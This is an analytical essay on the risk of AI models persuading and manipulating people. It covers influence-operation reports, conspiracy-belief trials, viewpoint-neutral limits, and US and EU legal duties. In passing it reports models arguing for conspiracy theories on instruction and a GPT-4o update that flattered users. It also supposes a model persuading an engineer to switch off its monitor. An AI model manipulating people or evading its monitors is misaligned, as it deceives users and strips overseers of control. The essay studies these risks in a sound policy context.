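Influence-operation reports have an advantage as evidence because they concern real people trying to do harm. They also reveal methods that no persuasion trial would uncover. For example, the operators of Data Center Bandwagon had ChatGPT edit a work report about Facebook that described building believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Facebook's investigators could use that information directly.

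This kind of information is becoming more valuable as models improve. The Burke Institute's website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light, a mistake an outsider can spot. Posts that ChatGPT had cleaned up would not contain it, but OpenAI could still see where the requests came from. Outside investigators may therefore come to depend on AI companies for clues they used to find themselves.

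But the information helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI told the relevant authorities about both October operations. Myers reported that Meta and other social media companies had scaled back their trust and safety teams under political pressure, and that the Trump administration had dismantled the government teams that combated attempts to disrupt voting. OpenAI's plan to handle persuasion through investigations therefore depends partly on institutions that are weaker than they were in 2023, when it first wrote about the risk.

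The consequence row shows the main reason that reports cannot replace a threshold. OpenAI has published no rule under which a Category Five operation, or even a Category Six, would affect the release of its next model. Even if an investigator finds that a model was essential to a damaging campaign, the only certain result is that OpenAI closes some accounts. None of the operations in the table was run by a domestic election campaign or a lobbying firm, so they give little idea of how strictly OpenAI applies its campaigning rule to the customers the rule most obviously covers.

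Relying on usage rules and reports instead of a threshold is reasonable for models that mainly save propagandists time. Bans and reports deal with the harm that has been observed, and a threshold would have added little. But if a model could change minds on a much larger scale, OpenAI would learn about that ability only after it had harmed people.

### Using both

OpenAI's 2023 mock scorecard included both kinds of evidence but combined them in a single score. A developer could keep the two results separate and use each when assessing the other.

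Investigators' findings would be a good guide to what the tests should cover. After the Cambodian case, a more useful test than OpenAI's old ones would have a model build trust with volunteers over several weeks and then ask them for a small real payment, refunded at the end. Investigators could also use test results to decide when to look harder. If a new model was much better than the last at persuading people in conversation, they could search for customers running large numbers of similar conversations, which a search for social media comments would miss.

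The developer would also have to find out how good its monitoring is. When a model reaches a High threshold in one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories, OpenAI identifies ways to measure how effective each safeguard is and sets a minimum. Persuasion is outside the framework, so that requirement does not apply to the investigations that replaced the category. OpenAI could meet it by paying contractors to run 20 mock operations on ChatGPT without telling the investigators. If the investigators found all 20, OpenAI could be 95% confident of catching at least 86% of operations like them, since

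0.86^20 ≈ 0.05.

The mock operators could not post publicly, so investigators would lack one of their usual sources of clues, and the test might slightly understate the investigators' ability. It would still be much better evidence than a count of banned networks.

A more ambitious step would be to let reports affect releases. For example, a developer could promise to run a full persuasion trial before releasing its next model if it found an operation of Category Four or higher in which its model had written material for the public. Bogus Bylines would have triggered this rule in October 2026, and Dark Clark probably would have too, because of the scripts and forged documents. A trial of a few thousand people takes weeks, so the burden would be modest.

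Such a rule would give a company a reason to search less thoroughly for influence operations or to rate what it finds a category lower, because each discovery could delay a product. At present, a company that exposes an operation looks vigilant and loses only some unwanted customers. Outsiders without access to the prompts would struggle to notice either change. The mock operations would reduce the incentive to search less thoroughly if an outside body ran them. An outsider who can see the account records would also need to check the ratings.

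## Limiting manipulation without judging viewpoints

A developer that relies on a threshold, usage rules or investigations will eventually stop a customer from persuading someone of something. Customers will often complain, sometimes correctly, that the company stopped them simply because it dislikes their opinion.

Critics of limits on AI persuasion argue that lawyers, clergy, charities and columnists persuade people for a living, and that this work is usually legal and often useful. They also argue that a company limiting persuasion has to decide which beliefs are harmful, and that its own politics may affect the answer. They add that users lose access to arguments they wanted to hear, and that a government can press a company into suppressing speech that the government could not suppress itself.

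In its October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI endorses "the freedom to have, hear, and discuss ideas" and tells its models not to avoid topics in a way that could shut some viewpoints out of public life. The February edition was similar. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, provided the model caused no significant harm. But the February edition also told the model not to facilitate targeted manipulation of political views, as Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records. OpenAI evidently thought that a model could discuss any idea and still refuse some ways of promoting it.

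Developers can measure persuasion without raising these objections, because a trial with volunteers stops nobody from speaking and a test can record how far opinions move without regard to their direction. The objections matter once a developer acts on the result by refusing requests or restricting access.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that a model's persuasive skill can do good comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain why they believed it, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their particular reasons, while a control group talked with the model about something else.

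The Los Angeles Times' *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024) describes one such argument. Some participants doubted that aircraft had brought down the twin towers, because burning jet fuel is not hot enough to melt steel. The model replied that the fuel burns hot enough to weaken steel.

The conversations averaged less than eight and a half minutes and reduced belief by about 20%, an effect that remained two months later. A 20% reduction lowers a rating of 80 to 64, which is still on the believing side of the scale, though more than a quarter of participants ended up uncertain. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and the rest misleading, and found no liberal or conservative bias in them.

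In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the trial, issued a warning to readers. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public dataset. That September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original paper. The reduction in belief is still about 20% and still present after two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

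The original team has also repeated the result. In the second of two experiments in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a conversation with GPT-5.2 lowered average belief in conspiracy theories from 80.5 to 65.9, while belief in the control group fell by 1.4 points. Of the people who had leaned towards their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

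The method also works on theories that are only a few days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Talking with a model reduced their belief compared with reading a fact sheet or discussing an unrelated topic. In some analyses but not others, they were also less inclined to believe different conspiracy theories one to two months later.

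### The same skill in the other direction

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model could do the reverse. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model that had instructions to argue either for it or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, with these average changes in belief on the 100-point scale:

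| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The same model talks people both out of a theory about chemtrails and into it, so a 10-point threshold would flag it in both cases.

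Making the model less persuasive would weaken both uses. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, while a model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. The skill seems to consist largely of finding facts relevant to a particular person's reasons, which is also what people want from a doctor or a teacher.

A threshold could still be useful if crossing it required safeguards but didn't require the developer to remove the model's persuasive skill. The developer would have to show that its safeguards reduced harmful persuasion without weakening beneficial persuasion. The third row shows that this is possible, since an instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by roughly two-thirds and left the beneficial one about the same. A propagandist who controlled the instructions would delete that instruction,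 but a developer can also train the model to be accurate. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory it had instructions to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

But someone has to know that the theories are false to tell which column of the table is the harmful one. The researchers had an AI model with web access check the theories, and it rated 91% false and 2% true, leaving about 7% in between. A developer that stopped its model from arguing for anything classed as a conspiracy theory would probably suppress a true claim occasionally.

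Defenders of free speech often argue that the remedy for bad arguments is more argument, and the experiments partly support them. After the model with no safeguards promoted a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief fell by 19 points, to below its original level. But the researchers arranged for every misled participant to hear the correction immediately. Outside an experiment, people may not look for one, particularly since participants rated the model that promoted their theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it.

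### Restricting the method

The main reply to the free-speech objections is that a developer can restrict how people persuade without restricting what they argue for. Such a rule would forbid a model to help with deception, such as inventing evidence; impersonation; hiding who is paying for a message; or targeting people because grief, fear or illness has made them easier to sway. The rule would be viewpoint-neutral, meaning it would apply in the same way whatever position the speech takes.

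Requiring disclosure should do little to weaken honest persuasion. In one version of the conspiracy conversations, researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably different from the usual 10.9. However, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, so the warning may have moderately weakened the effect. The researchers also disclosed only the model's aim, and people might react more strongly to learning that a company had paid for the conversation.

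Consider three invented pairs of requests, each from opposite sides of a political dispute:

| Dispute | One side wants | The other side wants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentences | A signed letter to voters with the true story of a woman killed by a man on early release | A signed letter to voters with the true story of a man who died in prison while serving ten years for theft | The model writes both |
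| School vouchers | 200 comments in favour from made-up parents, for a company that owns private schools | 200 comments against from made-up parents, for a teachers' union | The model refuses both |
| Voter identification | A leaflet claiming that 50,000 people voted illegally at the last election | A leaflet claiming that an identification law will stop 50,000 eligible people from voting | It depends on the figures |

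The prison letters are one-sided and meant to upset people, but the stories are true and readers know who sent them. If either campaign wanted a chatbot to find recently bereaved families and press them for support, the model should refuse. It is hard to say exactly where a moving story becomes exploitation, since a letter to every voter will reach some who are grieving. Targeting is a workable line because a developer can see it in the request, at least when the customer is open about it.

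The voucher comments are the easiest case, because the model does not need to know whether vouchers improve schools. It could offer both customers a signed leaflet instead. But either customer could get around the rule by asking for 200 short arguments in different styles and adding the parents' names later. A rule about method therefore still depends on investigators noticing how the text is used afterward.

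### When the dispute is about the facts

The rule fails for the voter identification leaflets because, to apply a ban on deception, the developer has to judge whether the two figures are accurate. If court records supported one and contradicted the other, the model would write one leaflet and refuse the other. That would be viewpoint-neutral, but the side it refused would probably see only that its opponents got their leaflet.

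The problem is worse if each figure comes from a think tank whose methods the other side rejects. The developer could defer to official statistics, but that lets the government settle claims about how it runs elections. Or it could have the model present both sides as equally credible, which would favour whichever side had the weaker evidence. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of even-handedness crude and proposes that a model should separate empirical claims from value judgements. That would help with the question of how strictly a country should check voters, which is about values, but it would not show whether the leaflet's figure of 50,000 was right.

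A narrower ban would require less of the developer. The model could refuse to invent evidence or to assert something the customer has admitted is false, and otherwise attribute disputed figures to their source, so each leaflet could report that a named group estimates 50,000. Some false claims would get through. That is probably acceptable in an argument about voting law, but much less so for a claim that a vaccine is deadly, because the evidence there is usually better and a mistake can kill people.

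Even perfect fact-checking would not stop people from misleading others with true statements. When GPT-4o had to be accurate and still agreed to argue for the theories, its arguments had 64% of the standard model's effect. In the first two experiments, where it was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of its conversations raised belief by about 11 points. The voter identification campaign could mislead people this way by describing three real cases of illegal voting and omitting that millions of people voted legally. But every advocate chooses which facts to mention, so a rule against choosing facts selectively would forbid advocacy.

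### Do the limits fall on one side?

Measurements of political slant from 2025 and 2026 do not show a consistent lean across models, and the slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in edited posts did not consistently favour one party. The clearest sign of a left-wing lean is that some open models adopted the positions of left-wing users far more often than those of radical-right users. But this comparison is uneven because "radical right" is a more extreme category than "left-wing".

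These results cover what models write and agree with, but the objection is about what they refuse. *SpecEval* (2025) comes somewhat closer. It audited 16 models from six companies, mainly by having a company's own model judge whether answers followed that company's published rules. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 averaged 79% compliance but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. This suggests that rules about manipulation are harder for a model to follow than most, but it doesn't show which side gains when a model breaks them.

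A developer could test for unequal refusals cheaply, without volunteers, by sending its model matched requests from both sides, like the three pairs above, and counting the refusals. If the model refused 10% of requests from one side and 15% from the other, the developer would need about 680 requests per side to detect the gap four times out of five. Writing requests that match is the difficult part, and the developer should probably have people from both sides check them.

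A rule that applies to everyone can also restrict one political group more than another. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, 39% of the people who described a conspiracy theory they believed were Democrats, compared with 52% of the people excluded because they had not described one. A ban on arguing for conspiracy theories would therefore probably have restricted Republicans more in that group. This is one survey of online volunteers, and an AI model classified which answers counted as conspiracy theories. Still, it is a good reason to write rules against faked evidence rather than lists of forbidden theories, because people of any viewpoint can fake evidence.

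### Neutrality as a condition of sale

President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It requires AI models that the US government buys to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

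The exception works like a rule about method because it allows slant that the developer discloses, but the main clause singles out a viewpoint, since its only example of a dogma comes from one side of politics. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had described diversity programmes as the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

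The guidance that followed was milder. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, told agencies how to apply the order to their purchases. *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025) describes its approach as a set of transparency requirements. Vendors can use training summaries or test scores to show that they comply, and agencies are not to demand model weights, as CDO Magazine reported. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

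The order governs only what agencies buy, not how companies treat their other customers. But a developer that sells to the government may find it simpler to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain two. The purchasing rule could then become indirect censorship, and a later administration could use the same kind of rule with a different list of dogmas. A developer could cite a published rule about method when officials of either party asked it to suppress a view.

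The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so OpenAI may refuse to write a leaflet for any reason. A law requiring it to refuse might violate the First Amendment, depending partly on whether a model's output counts as speech. That issue arose in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, the developer of a chatbot that her 14-year-old son had been using before he died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words but declined to hold at that stage that those words were protected speech, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*.

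Garcia argued that speech requires a human who intends to express something. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts that she relied on an old case in which judges declined to consider whether Blackie, a talking cat, had a right to free speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also argues that the judge was wrong. The digital-rights group EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology filed a brief arguing that a chatbot's output can reflect the choices of its creators and users. EFF warned that without First Amendment protection for chatbot output, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

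EFF's argument is strongest when a campaigner uses a model to draft a letter, because the speaker is clearly human. Garcia's argument is strongest when nobody chose the message, as with the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. In either case, a law against impersonation or faked evidence would probably be easier to defend than one that banned particular opinions.

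## Meeting legal duties on manipulation in the EU and the United States

Developers that sell the most capable AI models in the EU no longer decide alone whether to assess manipulation. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which come with the most advanced capabilities, can spread widely and significantly affect the EU market. A code of practice published on 10 July 2025 offers companies a way to show that they comply, and it lists manipulation among these risks.

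### From scenarios to a report

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It defines manipulation as a "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, aimed either at very large numbers of people or at the few who make high-stakes decisions. Manipulation can work through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. The chapter places particular emphasis on multi-turn conversations and on influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

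The Code's definition is broader than Google DeepMind's manipulation level, which requires harm at severe scale. A model that persuaded one defence minister to start a war could qualify, although a trial with volunteers would be a poor test of that ability. Honest persuasion presumably falls outside the definition, since an accurate argument distorts nothing, but the Code's glossary does not define distortion.

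A company that follows the Code has to take these steps:

1. It writes scenarios in which the harm could happen, such as a party using a chatbot to mislead undecided voters in private.
2. It gathers evidence, including tests that are at least "state-of-the-art", of what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be as rough as "unlikely" and "high impact".
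4. It compares the model with risk tiers and adds a safety margin. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.
5. It sends the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report with its reasons, its test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
6. It monitors the model after release and gives independent evaluators free access, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards.

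The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For other systemic risks, a company may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Samwald and colleagues do not allow this for the four named risks, so a signatory cannot cite immature science as a reason to set no tier for manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, follows the same reading. It always selects manipulation and always includes at least one tier that the developer's current models have not reached. METR adds that the template is not what it would recommend without the legal requirements.

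The sixth step would help with a problem in persuasion research. Outsiders usually have access only to the released model, so they cannot tell whether it is refusing to persuade or is unable to. The Code also partly addresses small harms that add up, because it lists the number of users as a possible source of risk. A company with a billion users should therefore take that number into account when it assesses its chatbot. However, each company assesses only its own models, and nobody has to add up the results.

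Some of the duties apply to harm far below the scale of a catastrophe. A signatory must report to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model's involvement led, even indirectly, to someone's death, and within 15 days for serious harm to a person's mental or physical health. If a chatbot persuaded one child to hurt himself, this would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the signatory could still have to report it.

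### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers manipulation, so it must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

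Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that it created legal uncertainties and included measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. He objected to the Code as a whole and did not single out manipulation.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act still requires Meta, which refused to sign, to assess systemic risks if its models are advanced enough. Meta has to find its own way of showing that it has done so, without the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

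Full enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU digital rules. The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code. A signatory that skipped the Code's manipulation steps would lose its easiest way to show compliance, and the Commission could ask how else it had assessed the risk. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any enforcement action over manipulation.

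### How OpenAI can sign the Code and still leave persuasion out

OpenAI had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, three and a half months after it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. When it explained its decision to sign, it cited the framework as one of the safety measures the Code would reinforce. It dated the framework to 2023, the year of the version that still tracked persuasion.

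OpenAI resolved the apparent contradiction in May 2026 by publishing the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the safety framework the Code requires. The Code does not require a company to cover every risk in one document, so OpenAI can leave persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework as long as it assesses manipulation elsewhere.

OpenAI's newer document probably does not do enough. It describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but covers manipulation in a single paragraph, which mentions "this risk tier" without describing one. OpenAI also has not published an estimate of the harm from manipulation, although the Code calls for an estimate for each risk.

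OpenAI and the Code also define manipulation differently. OpenAI's definition covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion, but leaves out the Code's references to high-stakes decision-makers, personalised targeting and long conversations. If manipulation mainly means organised campaigns, OpenAI has a fair argument for relying on monitoring after release, since investigators can look for groups of accounts that behave alike. That argument is much weaker for a model that distorts one person's beliefs over many conversations, a problem that testing before release might reveal.

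OpenAI's public document is only a summary. The AI Office receives the full framework and an unredacted report on each model, and either might include a manipulation tier. But that would not easily explain why OpenAI says it currently estimates harm for only the other three categories.

OpenAI could also try to use an exemption in the Code that lets a company do less for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already shown to be safe, or one on the market before the Code was published. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than that model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. OpenAI would therefore have to test the new model for manipulation to use the exemption.

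Elsewhere in the EU's approach, monitoring also supplements testing rather than replacing it. In July 2026, the AI Office and the signatories discussed how information about real-world use could support risk assessment. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes such information as a possible complement to pre-release evaluations.

### What the signatories have published

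Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework was about California's law. It listed cyberattack, weapons, and AI sabotage and loss of control as risks, but did not mention manipulation. Anthropic's later description of the framework includes harmful manipulation, probably because the EU Code requires signatories to assess that risk.

Anthropic has published at least one relevant test. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, which summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign, using 70 success criteria across two scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than earlier ones but needed substantial human direction for most practical steps. It could not manage networks of fake people effectively by itself. The fully trained model refused both tasks at the outset.

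The evaluation is useful because real propagandists seem to lack audiences and credible identities more than good prose. But it measures whether a model can organise a campaign, and a model that fails at this could still be very good at changing the mind of the person it is talking to. Anthropic separately tests influence operations in single-turn and multi-turn conversations.

| Company | Part of the Code signed | Main public evidence on manipulation |
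|---|---|---|
| Google | All | Trials with volunteers, and a finding that Gemini 3 Pro was below the company's manipulation level |
| Anthropic | All | Tests of whether a model can help with or run influence campaigns |
| xAI | Safety chapter | A codeword game against a small model |
| OpenAI | All | Reports on accounts it has banned, but apparently no assessment of a model since it signed |

The public may never see the fuller assessments. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. An outsider therefore cannot conclude from OpenAI's silence that it has broken a rule, though the AI Office can check.

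### The separate ban on manipulative systems

Article 5 of the EU AI Act also bans some manipulative AI systems outright. The ban covers particular uses of AI, however advanced the underlying model is. A recital explains that the banned systems use stimuli people cannot perceive, or other manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair their free choice and distort their behaviour in a significantly harmful way. The recital also covers people who know about the technique but cannot resist it.

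A regulator could use the ban to investigate an insurer whose chatbot frightened patients out of surgery, even if the chatbot ran on a small and rather unpersuasive model. The Code would apply only to the developer of a highly capable model, who should have considered this kind of use before release.

The ban and the other rules for particular systems may not be enough to protect elections. The Act classifies systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but the European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a democracy-support group, points out that intent is hard to prove when a tool has several uses, so software for targeting advertisements or making deepfakes might escape the rule. The group also notes that the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not explicitly address elections, and it welcomed the Code's references to democratic processes and harmful manipulation.

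### California's law and other state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The EU Code lists manipulation as a risk, whereas SB 53 covers persuasion only if it meets a definition of catastrophic risk based on mass deaths or very large losses.

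OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it also uses to comply with SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The hypothetical anti-vaccine campaign that killed 5,000 people would exceed the death threshold a hundredfold, but a court might not regard a million separate decisions to refuse a vaccine as one incident. An election that chatbots gradually swung would be even harder to fit within this definition, because it might involve no deaths or property losses.

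Persuasion is more likely to qualify through loss of control. OpenAI includes in that category a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Extortion relies on threats, and theft can involve deception. If a model acting on its own tricked 200,000 people out of $5,000 each, the losses would reach $1 billion, but they might not count as a single incident. A model that persuaded an engineer to switch off its monitor might count as evading control, but the resulting harm would still have to be large enough.

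Lawful political persuasion by a human campaign that uses a chatbot fits neither description. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement is consistent with this, since it did not list manipulation among the risks when it described how the company would comply with California's law. A developer that stopped testing for manipulation would therefore probably have more to explain to EU regulators than to California's.

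Whether New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover persuasion also depends on how they define harm. A definition that sets only a size of harm could cover persuasion, while one that also lists the means, such as weapons or crimes by an unsupervised model, probably excludes most of it. Requiring the harm to come from one incident narrows the definition further.

### Should the law name a risk that is hard to measure?

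The best reason to put manipulation into law is that companies can drop voluntary commitments whenever they want, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. In supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments under competitive pressure. Its argument was about transparency on catastrophic risks, but it applies at least as well to manipulation, which OpenAI has already dropped. A signatory to the EU Code that changes its framework must record how and why.

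A legal duty would also make slow trials with volunteers less costly to a company, because its rivals would have to run them too.

Opponents can answer that a legal duty to measure something does not make it measurable. Different persuasion tests rank the leading models differently, so a company could satisfy the requirement for a measurable tier by choosing a test on which its model does badly. The codeword game, for example, produces an exact score, and xAI's models lose at it. The Code's demand for state-of-the-art tests partly guards against this. Researchers have now run large trials with people, so the AI Office could refuse to accept a game between two models, though it would need staff who know the research well enough.

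Defining "distortion" is a more serious difficulty. Officials who decide when influence becomes distortion have some power over political argument, which creates a risk of bias and censorship. The risk is small while a company only has to run a trial and report the result, but it grows if a model reaches a tier where the company has to restrict what people can use it for. The Trump administration has already accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, according to Bertuzzi, and a dispute over election speech would be much harder to settle than one over paperwork.

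The companies also don't agree that manipulation belongs beside the other risks. Anthropic hosts a policy proposal that prioritizes biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those risks worse. The proposal omits manipulation, even though Anthropic assesses manipulation to meet its legal duties. A legislator could reasonably follow the proposal and have a small regulator focus on dangers that could lead more directly to mass death.

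Current evidence supports requiring tests and disclosure more strongly than it supports a legal limit on how persuasive a model may be. Researchers can measure how much a model changes volunteers' opinions, and publishing the results would let others dispute the methods. They cannot yet say which result would make a disaster likely, so any numerical limit in law would be arbitrary. The EU Code avoids fixing a number by letting each company set its own tiers, but companies share much of their evidence only with the AI Office. If the trial results for every major model were published, outsiders could see when a tier was badly chosen, and legislators would not have to set the tiers themselves.
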